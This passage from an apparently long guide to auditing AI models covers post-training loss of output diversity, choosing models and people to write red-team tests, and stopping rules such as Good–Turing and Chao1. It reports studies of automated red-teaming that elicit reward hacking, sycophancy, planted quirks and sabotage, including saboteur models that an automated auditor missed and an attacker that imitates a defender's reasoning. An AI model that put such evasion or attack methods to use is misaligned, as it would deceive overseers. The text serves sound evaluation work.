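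| Version | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training is not always the main cause. Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came while it was learning from example answers, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect this is because only two other models had written them. Instruct learned from a wider mix of sources and lost less at that stage, but more during preference training. For a third line of models, the developers skipped both stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Those models kept 93% of the diversity but were much less accurate. They solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

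Karouzos and colleagues also checked how much of the loss in diversity came from removing errors. When they compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. An auditor who finds that an assistant's answers are less varied than its base model's should check whether the missing answers were any good before calling the loss a defect.

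Whether post-training appears to narrow a model's outputs also depends on the measure of diversity. On story prompts, the reasoning model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on another. An auditor who counted only distinct phrases would have reported that post-training made the stories more diverse.

All these figures come from sampling at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, so the percentages might be different at temperature 1 without truncation.

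### Topics in a base model and an assistant

*From Simulation to Enaction* provides the most direct evidence on topic shares. It reports an experiment with eight open prompts, which asked for a food, a sport, a philosopher and so on, without saying which. An assistant and a base model each completed every prompt 50 times at temperature 1. For all eight prompts, the assistant's most common topic made up a larger share of its completions than the base model's did, and the assistant produced fewer different topics.

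A sample of 50 completions has a 36% chance of missing a topic that appears in 2% of the model's outputs, so the topic counts are probably too low, especially for the base model.

The assistant's topic also seems to be fixed before it writes the first word. When the researchers started its reply with a different topic, such as haggis, its predictions of the words that followed became less certain. The same openings made the base model's predictions more certain.

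Post-trained models are also narrower on some kinds of text than on others. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the median entropy of the next token was 0.02 nats in its own chat replies (equivalent to about 1.02 equally likely tokens) and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text without a chat template (about 5.7 tokens). This comparison changes both the text and the format, but it is consistent with the finding by Yun and colleagues that the template itself reduces variety.

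Assistants' answers are not always less varied than people's. Skobelev and colleagues measured the chance that two independent answers to a question match, then divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers vary less than people's. On survey questions, three of the four small assistants they tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. For solutions to programming problems, where they used average similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one assistant was more varied than human programmers. An auditor therefore can't correct for post-training by assuming that every assistant is too narrow by the same amount.

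Further training on human answers brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and moved them towards 1 on the programming problems. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's match probability and the human one can't exceed the square root of KL(p ‖ q), where p is the human distribution and q the model's. A model that fits human answers closely must therefore have about as much variety as they do. Preference training optimizes for reward rather than for this fit, so it offers no such guarantee.

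### The dispute over homogeneity

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Hivemind* that different assistants also give similar answers to each other, which would mean an auditor can't restore the lost range simply by sampling more assistants. They drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between a model's responses was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

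In one well-known example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. Plotted in two dimensions, their responses formed one large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 models and 750 responses. They had a model record what each response compared time to, rather than relying on a plot. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%, followed by a long tail of less common metaphors. The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses contained several metaphors. In 2,150 of the original responses that Jiang and colleagues shared, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The two-dimensional plot had made the second group look more important than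 it was.

The responses are still concentrated after the number of clusters is corrected. The long tail came largely from five models that often listed several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, rivers appeared in 85.1%, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but they found that time was one of the least diverse of the twelve topics they tried, so the results for time exaggerate how narrow the models are in general.

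The more important disagreement concerns the similarity threshold of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. That comparison makes 0.8 look extremely high because it leaves out the similarity that comes from answering the same request. Two such answers share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas, and the median similarity was about 0.7.

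Some convergence remains after this correction. When Jiang and colleagues used min-p, a decoding rule meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs of responses to the same request still had a similarity above 0.8. This is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The ratio is rough because it is unclear what the 61.2% measures. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a share of pairs, but their chart for ordinary sampling counts requests by average similarity. If the min-p figure does the same, Schaeffer and colleagues are comparing two different quantities.

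Jiang and colleagues also pooled the responses of 25 models to each request and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average. They took this as a sign that models are hard to tell apart. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 responses drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, while if the models were completely distinct, the 50 most similar would all come from one. The observed eight is between 1 and 22, so the models overlap but are still distinguishable.

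The two papers are closer on some points than the dispute suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues as writing that the responses "form just two primary clusters", but a more mildly worded version of Jiang and colleagues' paper calls the clusters two prominent regions of the plot. That version also describes the similarity of unrelated responses as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline".

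Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one through crowdsourcing but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. "Time is a river" is a very old metaphor, and a model that used it in 80% of its answers might be repeating a strong tendency in its training data. An auditor with access to that data could test this by counting its metaphors for time. The studies show that the answers are concentrated, but without such a count they don't show that the answers are more concentrated than the training data.

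### Getting a wider sample

If the developer has released the base model, the auditor can avoid the effects of post-training by sampling from it. In the book reviews, switching from Llama 2 Chat to its base model reduced the share of books with only positive reviews from 82.1% to 5.9%, a far larger change than any prompt produced. The auditor still needs to sample from the assistant to describe what users will see. If only the assistant is available, the auditor can't use measurements from another model family to correct for post-training, because even the two Olmo versions lost variety at different points, though they went through the same stages.

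Another approach is to ask the assistant for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues request five answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, this produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time. In their test on poems, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B retained 23.8% of the base model's diversity when asked for single poems and 66.8% with verbalized sampling.

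The gain may not come from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared that approach with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many valid ones. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 92.4% of the valid answers when given the plain request and 93.8% when also asked for probabilities. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.8% and 87.2%. An auditor who only wants to know which answers a model can give could start with the plain request.

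Karouzos and colleagues tested one technique applied after training, turning off the model's written reasoning, and it did not restore variety. They conclude that such techniques can't solve the problem by themselves. But they didn't ask for several answers at once, so their experiment doesn't conflict with the gains that Zhang and colleagues report. Those gains were partial, since a third of the base model's diversity on the poems was still missing.

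Schaeffer and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced their plain request for a metaphor with five alternative wordings, fixed in advance. The strongest, which told the model to act as a poet known for startling images, nearly tripled the number of independent directions in which the embeddings of all the models' responses varied, from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The labelling model also left many more responses unclassified, 39–45% under the strongest wordings compared with 20% under the plain one, which makes the count of ideas less reliable. An auditor who tries several prompts should count the new categories each one adds and read some of the unclassified texts.

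### Why more variety does not restore the proportions

Asking a model for a list evens out how often each answer appears. Zhang and colleagues tested 40 questions, such as "Name a US state", and collected 100 answers to each in lists of 20. If no list repeats an item, each state can appear at most five times in those 100 answers, so a state that accounts for 12% of state mentions in the corpus could reach only 5%. Asking for all fifty states would give each exactly 2%, which covers every state but gives no information about how often the corpus mentions each one.

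Asking a model to give probabilities might avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, averaged ten replies, and compared the average with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open training corpus. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.12, while asking for one state at a time mostly produced California and Texas. Measured in nats, a divergence of 0.12 still allows up to about 24% of the probability to be on the wrong states. The divergence for an even split would be a useful baseline, since an auditor could guess that split without a model.

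RedPajama is not Claude's corpus, and a model can also estimate how often people mention California from the state's population. Stated probabilities are therefore estimates of frequency, which may be accurate even if the model's own corpus had a different mix. For a topic without well-known statistics, such as the share of legal text in training, the model may have no basis for an estimate.

A model's statements can also differ from its behavior. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) studied models used in place of survey respondents. Asking for the whole distribution of responses in one call, rather than collecting one response per call, cut the gap from the human results by more than half. Developers can reduce this mismatch through training. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained models to draw answers in line with their stated probabilities,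 and the error fell on every test set, including a task left out of training. An auditor of a finished model can't train it this way, so a stated distribution should not replace repeated sampling as a measure of what users receive.

A model's output can match its training data exactly in variety and still have the wrong proportions. Suppose a corpus has 70% of its texts on topic A, 20% on B and 10% on C, and an auditor adjusts the prompts until the model's output has 10% on A, 20% on B and 70% on C. Both have an effective number of topics of 2.23 and a 54% chance that two random texts share a topic. Any measure that ignores which topic is which would show an exact match, even though the auditor would have the largest and smallest topics swapped.

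## Choosing the models that write the tests

An assistant that keeps giving the same few answers will also tend to write the same few tests, so the suite may miss some situations entirely. A generator model also can't write tests about material it hasn't learned, and it may refuse to write them on some topics.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write test cases for another and used a classifier to pick out the harmful replies. This was an early demonstration of generated tests for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Until then, people had mostly written such tests by hand. In current tools, the generator often builds a whole scenario and conversation.

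### From a described behaviour to a test

In Petri, the model chosen as auditor writes nearly everything the target reads. It starts from a seed of about a paragraph, such as one from Meridian Labs about sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) towards a user in a manic episode. The auditor invents the user, drafts the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and conducts the conversation, by default for up to 30 turns. It can also create imaginary tools for the target and make up their results. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.

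Anthropic says its researchers choose seeds by brainstorming behaviours and situations, writing drafts, and dropping those that seem unlikely to give useful results. They try the drafts on several targets, sometimes including older models that misbehave more readily. When a seed was vague, the auditor model often filled the gaps with implausible details, so the researchers added concrete background and varied the names and places. The auditor model then has less to invent, so the choice of model matters less. Anthropic also cautions that a target's absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit each behaviour, a number it calls largely arbitrary.

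*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) also lets a model choose the situations, using a four-stage process. The user supplies a description of one behaviour and, if available, some example transcripts. A model first writes an account of how the behaviour appears and why it matters. In the ideation stage, a model turns this account into detailed scenarios. In the rollout stage, a model simulates a user and any tools in a conversation with the target. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The user can assign a different model to each stage.

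| Decision | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Which situations to test | The researcher, through the seeds | The ideation model |
| What the target reads | The auditor model | The rollout model, following the scenario |
| What to do when the target resists | The auditor model, which can go back and retry | The rollout model, which can't go back |
| Whether the behaviour occurred | The judge model | The judge model |

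Bloom has a diversity setting that controls how many scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a suite of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios and four variations of each, so the auditor shouldn't treat it as 50 independent tests.

### What changes when the model changes

To test the ideation stage, Gupta and colleagues asked four models to write suites of 100 questions that would reveal political bias in a target. All four models spread their questions fairly evenly over topics, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant, Kimi K2 wrote far more with a conservative slant than the other models did, and almost all of GPT-5's questions were neutral. An auditor who used only GPT-5 would have learned little about how the target handles slanted questions.

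A mixture of the four models would have fixed that, but it would still have had few questions about culture, the third of the three types in the classification. None of the models wrote many of them, and giving the generator example questions, web access or a different amount of reasoning didn't help. Someone had to notice the shortage by comparing the questions with a list.

The generator's settings matter as well as the choice of model. Gupta and colleagues say in their main text that reasoning had no meaningful effect on the scenarios, but they report in their appendix that switching off extended thinking produced an almost perfect ideological balance.

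For the rollout stage, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios, targets and judge fixed and changed only the model that conducted the conversation. The targets came in pairs: an ordinary Claude model, and the same model with hidden instructions to show some quirk. One quirk was to become more and more upbeat during a conversation. The average scores of the two versions differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 conducted the conversation, and by about six with each of the other three models. GPT-5 mostly failed to bring out a quirk that was there. This doesn't make it a poor test writer in general, since they found it especially good at simulating technical environments, though they call that impression anecdotal.

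Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found a similar gap in Petri. They had GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audit both Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on coding tasks. One behaviour they measured was reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible task. The two targets averaged 4.8 and 3.9 out of 10 when Grok was the auditor, but both scored near the bottom of the scale when GPT-5.6 was the auditor. Each average comes from only 20 conversations, and Grok had a higher reasoning setting, so the gap may not be due to the auditor model alone.

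The low scores partly reflected how little the auditor models had been told about the behaviour. In a further experiment, Slater and colleagues gave them transcripts of the target attempting a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract. Reward hacking scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1, and the abstract alone, only a few sentences long, produced most of the increase. However, the increase disappeared when the researchers described the behaviour differently, and there was no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests.

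Programming allows a more objective comparison, because a researcher can insert small bugs into a program and count how many the tests catch. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had ten model configurations write tests for 100 pieces of code, using four prompts each. Model choice explained 2.16% of the variation in the share of bugs caught, and prompt choice explained 0.56%. The researchers conclude that developers should choose the model before tuning the prompt.

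The ratio of 3.9 makes the choice of configuration look more important than it is. Both effects are small, and all ten configurations caught between 90.2% and 96.2% of the bugs. The study also compared ten configurations with only four prompts, and a factor with more options tends to explain more variation by chance. Dividing each factor's share of the variation by its number of options minus one, as analysis of variance does, reduces the ratio to about 1.3. Some of the configurations were the same model with a different reasoning setting. The comparison also covers only suites that ran successfully. Configurations differed substantially in how often their suites ran, which may matter more to an auditor than a few percentage points of bugs caught.

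The differences between models can also depend on the prompt. Sanli, Kilincceker and Cetinkaya (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models for Automated Model-Based Test Generation*, gave five models a map of a system's states and asked for tests that covered every transition between them. For the largest system, a website with 259 transitions, coverage ranged from 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 90.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. A second prompt narrowed the range to 60–91%. On a banking website, Claude Opus 4.5 covered none of the transitions with the first prompt and all of them with the second.

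Each of these figures comes from a single generated suite, and a zero may mean only that the output had the wrong format. Sanli and colleagues found that GPT models at first wrote Python scripts instead of the tests, until the prompt included an instruction not to. Before ruling out a generator that appears to fail, an auditor should therefore read a few of its outputs.

A high success rate is not a reason to rely on one model to write the tests, because the rate can rise while the prompts become less varied. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed an attacker model that adapted over successive rounds. By round 12, its prompts for any one harmful behaviour were 37% to 39% less spread out in an embedding space, and its attacks succeeded more often than at the start. The prompts had shifted towards hypothetical framing. The loss of spread was smaller among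 prompts of similar length, and the experiment had no comparison group, so the cause is uncertain.

### Whether a suite favours the model that wrote it

A generated benchmark can also be unfair to some of the models it compares. Suppose a model writes 1,000 factual questions and an answer key, and the key is wrong for 50 of them. If the same model takes the test, it will tend to repeat its mistakes and get credit for them. A different model that answered every question correctly would score 95%.

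In a safety suite, the bias could go in either direction. A generator might write attacks that resemble those its developer trained it to resist, which would make its model family look safer. Or it might write the kind of request that its family is most likely to follow, which would make that family look less safe.

An auditor can measure the effect by having two models each write a test suite, then running both suites on both models. Suppose the failure rates are as follows.

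| | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suite written by A | 6% | 12% |
| Suite written by B | 10% | 8% |

Each model looks safer on the suite it wrote. If this advantage is the same size for both, each model fails 4 percentage points less often on its own suite, and B's true failure rate is 2 points higher than A's. An auditor with only A's suite would have put the difference at 6 points, and one with only B's suite would have wrongly concluded that B was safer.

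The same model must judge throughout, preferably one from a third model family. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites research in which GPT-4, as a judge, favoured its own outputs. This scoring bias could make a test suite look biased when its tests are fair.

The experiments with Petri and Bloom don't establish how large the writer's advantage is. In Slater and colleagues' study, Grok was both an auditor model and a target, but GPT-5.6 was never a target, so half of the comparison is missing. Gupta and colleagues compared 16 models from several developers, but used Claude Opus 4.1 at every stage. As a check, they reproduced an earlier ranking of four models by their tendency to favour themselves, but all four were Claude models, so the agreement can't show whether the suite is biased for or against Claude. Petri 2.0's main comparison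 is better suited to the question because Anthropic ran every seed with both a Claude and a GPT auditor model and had judges from three developers score every transcript. Splitting those scores by auditor model and by the target's family would show whether either auditor model produced more favourable scores for its own family.

### People as test writers

People bring knowledge that a model may lack, but one person can test only a little in a short session. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students, most of whom had never done any red teaming, to find failures in a shopping assistant. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help, in varying order. In the AI-assisted part, one agent suggested test messages, another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report.

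With help, the average success rate per student rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better, six did worse, and 35 had no success in either condition. Students also tried more kinds of attack, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5.

The group as a whole gained less from the AI suggestions. Even without them, the 71 students together covered every attack strategy and every failure type on the researchers' list, although only two students tried to extract private information and only two claimed false credentials. With the suggestions, at least four students tried each strategy, and the median number of students per strategy rose from 10 to 21.5. AI suggestions may be most useful to an auditor with few people, since a large group can cover the same categories without help, though with fewer attempts at some.

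The suggesting agent chose from the same list of strategies that the researchers used for labelling, so the study could hardly show whether AI help leads to new kinds of attack. The agent and the shopping assistant also both ran on Gemini 2.5 models, and an agent from another model family might have suggested different attacks.

The flags may also explain part of the rise in success, because the students themselves judged whether an attack had succeeded. The flagging agent reported a failure in 89% of the assisted exchanges, and when it did, students chose the same failure category 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. They didn't accept every flag as a success, since they counted only 16.5% of assisted messages as successful. But a panel that didn't know which condition each conversation came from would give a more reliable figure, and Park and colleagues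 recommend using one in future studies.

Suggestions also influenced what people wrote on their own. Students' own messages succeeded 12.9% of the time during the assisted session, compared with 4.4% in the unassisted session. Some students had apparently learned new tactics. But six said they were drawn towards the agent's way of writing, and one recalled, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style." If an auditor wants independent human tests, people should write them before they see any from a model.

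*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. One of its attacks imitates the defending model's reasoning, so the defending model might treat the attacker's text as its own. The developers read examples and judged the attacks highly diverse, but they still think people may come up with scenarios or whole classes of attack that the model doesn't produce.

People are also useful for reading test transcripts. In an Anthropic experiment with three saboteur models, the automated auditor identified only one by itself. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour. The tests had already produced the evidence, so a better test writer would not have solved the problem.

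### When two generators miss the same faults

The value of a second generator depends on whether it finds what the first one missed. Suppose generators A and B each miss 20% of a target's faults. If their misses are independent, 20% × 20% = 4% of the faults escape both. If the misses are correlated, more escape. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the standard formula

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)),

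where p_A and p_B are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses. With ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so 12% of the faults escape. B now catches only 40% of what A missed, compared with 80% when the misses are independent. At ρ = 1, B adds nothing.

A weaker generator can therefore be the better one to pair with A. Suppose generator C misses 40% of the faults, twice as many as B, but its misses are independent of A's. Together, A and C miss only 20% × 40% = 8% of the faults, compared with 12% for A and B. An auditor who picked the two generators with the best individual results would choose A and B and miss more faults.

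Models from different developers aren't necessarily independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judge models from seven families carried only about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges. They also describe an experiment in which people independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone, regardless of what the writers have in common.

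The benefit of adding more generators depends on why their misses overlap. Suppose each generator misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two is 0.44. About 4.9% of faults then escape any pair. If no such model can catch some faults, about 4.6% would still escape nine generators. If faults simply vary in difficulty, only 0.9% might escape all nine. Both explanations fit the same results for pairs, so an auditor has to run at least three generators on the same known faults to tell which is right.

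### A new auditor or a new model family

An organisation with a limited budget may have to choose between hiring an outside auditor and giving its own team a different model. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare these options in a protocol that grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the target, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

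In Ghanem and Al-Bander's comparison, an outside firm that uses the target's own model family finds and reports 8.9% of the faults that the target missed, while an internal team that uses different models finds and reports 51.6%. Both figures are for the kinds of fault that each audit handles worst. They come from a mathematical model whose inputs the researchers chose, and no one has measured them in a real audit.

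Under the paper's assumptions, the outside firm's reviewer comes from the target's family and has 90% of its misses for reasons it shares with the target. With a miss rate of 10% for both, the reviewer catches only about 9.9% of what the target missed. The firm reports 90% of those catches, or 8.9% of what the target missed. For the internal team's reviewer, the assumption is that shared causes account for only 5% of misses, so it catches about 86% of what the target missed. The team reports only 60% of those catches, or about 52% of what the target missed, on the assumption that staff are less free to disclose problems.

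The comparison favours the internal team by giving it models from several vendors, fixed rule-based checks and better-protected records, as well as a change of model family. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate a more cautious version, in which shared causes account for 46% of the misses, the value implied by the panel of nine judges. This lowers the internal team's figure to 30.6%.

That is still over three times the outside firm's figure, but it depends on the assumption of 90%. If shared causes accounted for less than about 65% of a same-family reviewer's misses, the outside firm would do better than the team in the cautious version. Auditors don't yet know whether the share for real models is above or below that level. Even so, a contract with an outside firm should specify which models the firm will use, because an independent company using the target's own model may repeat that model's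 blind spots.

### A procedure for choosing test writers

A pilot on a few dozen situations can show which generators are worth their cost. The auditor should take the situations from a list that no generator helped write, and give the same instructions to at least three models from different developers. One of them may belong to the target's family. The target and judge should stay the same throughout, because an auditor who changed the generator and the judge together couldn't tell which had caused a difference. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) compared eight ways of judging identical outputs and found one case where the choice of method changed which model looked more robust.

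The pilot should also run one generator twice. A second run of any generator will add something new, so a different model is worth including only if it adds more than the repeat run does.

People should write some of the tests, ideally people who know the field in which the target will work. Others should come from real use, such as incident reports, complaints or a random sample of past requests, with personal details removed. These matter because common safety prompts are very different from what users send, as Kaur's comparison showed. Real cases can also seed generated tests. Gupta and colleagues used two real examples to seed a suite about users with delusions. The auditor should keep the original cases as tests too, since a generator may change the details that made them difficult.

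After running the tests, the auditor sorts the confirmed failures into kinds and counts how many kinds each source found that no other source did. The numbers below are invented.

| Source | Tests | Failures | Kinds of failure | Kinds found by no other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 400 | 60 | 12 | 2 |
| Generator B | 400 | 45 | 11 | 1 |
| Specialists | 60 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Real use | 200 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

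In 60 tests, the specialists found three kinds of failure that no other source found, though the two generators found far more failures overall. The last column can mislead an auditor who uses it to drop several sources at once. Suppose A and B had both found the same five further kinds, which the specialists and the real cases missed. The column wouldn't count those five as unique to either generator. Dropping both generators would therefore lose eight kinds, even though dropping either one alone would lose only one or two.

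The auditor also needs to check what the generators refused to write, because refusals tend to fall on the most dangerous subjects. In Slater and colleagues' study, the provider's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 as a possible cybersecurity risk when it tried to test for harmful compliance. This happened in two of the three conditions, but not when the researchers supplied a codebase. They had to exclude GPT-5.6's results for that behaviour. They also replaced their first choice of judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused too often. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) left out 32 of Petri 2.0's 181 seeds, some because they triggered content filters.

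A low overall refusal rate can hide a large gap in one subject. Suppose an auditor requests 1,000 tests, 50 of them about weapons, and the generator refuses 3% of all requests. If all 30 refusals concern weapons, only 20 weapons tests remain. If the target passes all 20, the upper 95% limit on its failure rate for weapons is 13.9%, compared with 5.8% if it had passed all 50. The auditor should count refusals separately for each subject and fill the gaps with another generator or with tests written by people.

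A generator may write a milder test than the auditor requested without openly refusing, so a person should compare a sample of requests with the tests that came back. Software errors can also prevent a test without any refusal. In one of Slater and colleagues' runs, the auditor model wrote its commands as plain text, so no audit took place, but the target still received the lowest score for misbehaviour. An automated summary would count that run as a clean result, so the auditor should confirm that each conversation took place before including its score.

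## Deciding when more generation would add little

A generator model can keep writing tests indefinitely, so the auditor needs a rule for stopping. A common one is to count the different kinds of test found so far and stop when the count levels off. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, consider this unsatisfactory for fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. New behaviours become exponentially harder to find as testing goes on, so the count may level off only because the remaining kinds are rare.

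In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) calculate how quickly the returns diminish. If the j-th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/j^α, finding twice as many kinds takes about 2^α times as many tests. With α = 2, an auditor who found 300 kinds in 1,000 tests would need about 4,000 tests in total to find 600.

Two other stopping rules are more informative. An auditor can use the items that occurred only once or twice to estimate what the sample is missing, or can prompt the model about every item in its outputs until no new items appear.

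### Estimating the missing mass

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 tests independently and sorts them into clusters of similar tests. Of these clusters, 120 contain one test and 50 contain two. Finer sorting would give more clusters with only one test. The auditor wants to know the missing mass, which is the probability that the next test belongs to a cluster not yet seen.

Let pₓ be the probability that a test belongs to cluster x. The chance that x is still unseen after n tests is (1 − pₓ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

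E[missing mass after n tests] = Σ pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ.

Now consider the clusters that occur exactly once. Any of the n tests could be the one that belongs to x, and the other n − 1 must all miss it, so the chance is n·pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹. If f₁ is the number of clusters that occur once, then

E[f₁]/n = Σ pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 tests. In a large sample one test makes almost no difference, so f₁/n is a good estimate of the missing mass. In the example it is 120/1,000, or 12%. The estimate is useless in very small samples: as *Forking* (2026) notes, it always equals 100% after a single draw.

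This is the Good–Turing estimator. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park. The estimator helps most with rare items, while the observed share is more accurate for common ones.

If f₂ is the number of clusters that occur twice, the standard error is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n. Here that is 1.5 percentage points, which gives a range of about 9% to 15%. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. The one Kalai and colleagues quote puts the missing mass within 16 percentage points of the estimate with 95% confidence for 1,000 draws, and within 1.6 points for 100,000.

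The doubletons also show how fast the missing mass is falling. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates the fall per draw as 2f₂/n², which is 0.01 percentage points in the example. The next hundred tests would therefore lower the missing mass from 12% to about 11% and reveal eleven or twelve new clusters. If each test costs a dollar, each new cluster would cost about nine dollars, and the auditor can decide whether that is worth it.

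*STADS* (2018) proposed this kind of stopping rule for fuzzing, where the "clusters" are paths through a program. In one example, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was seven in a million after twelve hours and less than one in a million after a day. *STADS* treats this estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes a new vulnerability, which holds only if any new vulnerability must lie on a new path. An auditor of a language model can't assume the equivalent. A target may handle 499 requests in a familiar cluster safely and fail on the next one, and the Good–Turing estimate doesn't limit the chance of such a failure.

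### How many kinds are missing

The missing 12% could consist of a hundred clusters or a million. The Chao1 formula, published by Anne Chao in 1984, gives a minimum. Let λₓ = n·pₓ be the number of tests expected in cluster x. If the counts follow Poisson distributions, which is a close approximation for rare clusters, the expected numbers of clusters that occur zero times, once and twice are

f₀ = Σ e^(−λₓ),  f₁ = Σ λₓe^(−λₓ),  f₂ = ½ Σ λₓ²e^(−λₓ).

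The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that f₁² can't exceed f₀ × 2f₂. Rearranging gives

f₀ ≥ f₁²/(2f₂) = 120²/100 = 144.

So at least about 144 clusters are missing. This bound is exact only if all clusters are equally likely, which real clusters never are, so the true number is usually higher. If exactly 144 are missing, their average probability is one in 1,200. The data can't rule out ten times as many missing clusters, each a tenth as likely.

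The same formula applies to vocabulary. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), Shakespeare's known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Chao1 implies that he knew at least 23,800 more.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses Chao1 to estimate how many useful pieces of prompt wording its search has yet to find. The main text gives f₁²/(2f₂) as the total number of pieces, although this formula estimates only the missing ones. In practice, the researchers add the number already found and replace the fraction with f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which still works when no piece occurs exactly twice. In the example, this fraction gives an estimate of 140 unseen clusters. The paper states that the result covers only what its own search methods have not yet drawn, not what other methods could find.

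Spangher and colleagues also worried that a missing piece might matter far more than any they had found. They tried to model the largest effects statistically, but the model failed, so they relied on checks against past runs, where forecasts up to eight pieces ahead had very small errors. The problem is more serious for a safety auditor, who may know that 144 clusters are missing but not whether one of them contains the worst failure.

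An auditor can use Chao1 to estimate coverage by dividing the number of clusters found by the estimated total. *AgentAssay* (2026) does this for the paths an AI agent takes through a task, and shows that estimated coverage can fall when a test finds something new. Suppose the 1,000 tests found 300 clusters and Chao1 estimates a total of 444, so coverage is 67.6%. If the next test finds a new cluster, the estimated number of missing clusters rises from 144 to 146.4, and coverage drops to 67.3%.

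Because the estimates fluctuate like this, an auditor who recalculates after every test and stops the first time estimated coverage passes 90% will tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too high. It is better to fix the checkpoints in advance and confirm the result with a fresh batch. If none of 300 new independent tests starts a new cluster, the missing mass is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

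### KnowSum and the limits of forecasting

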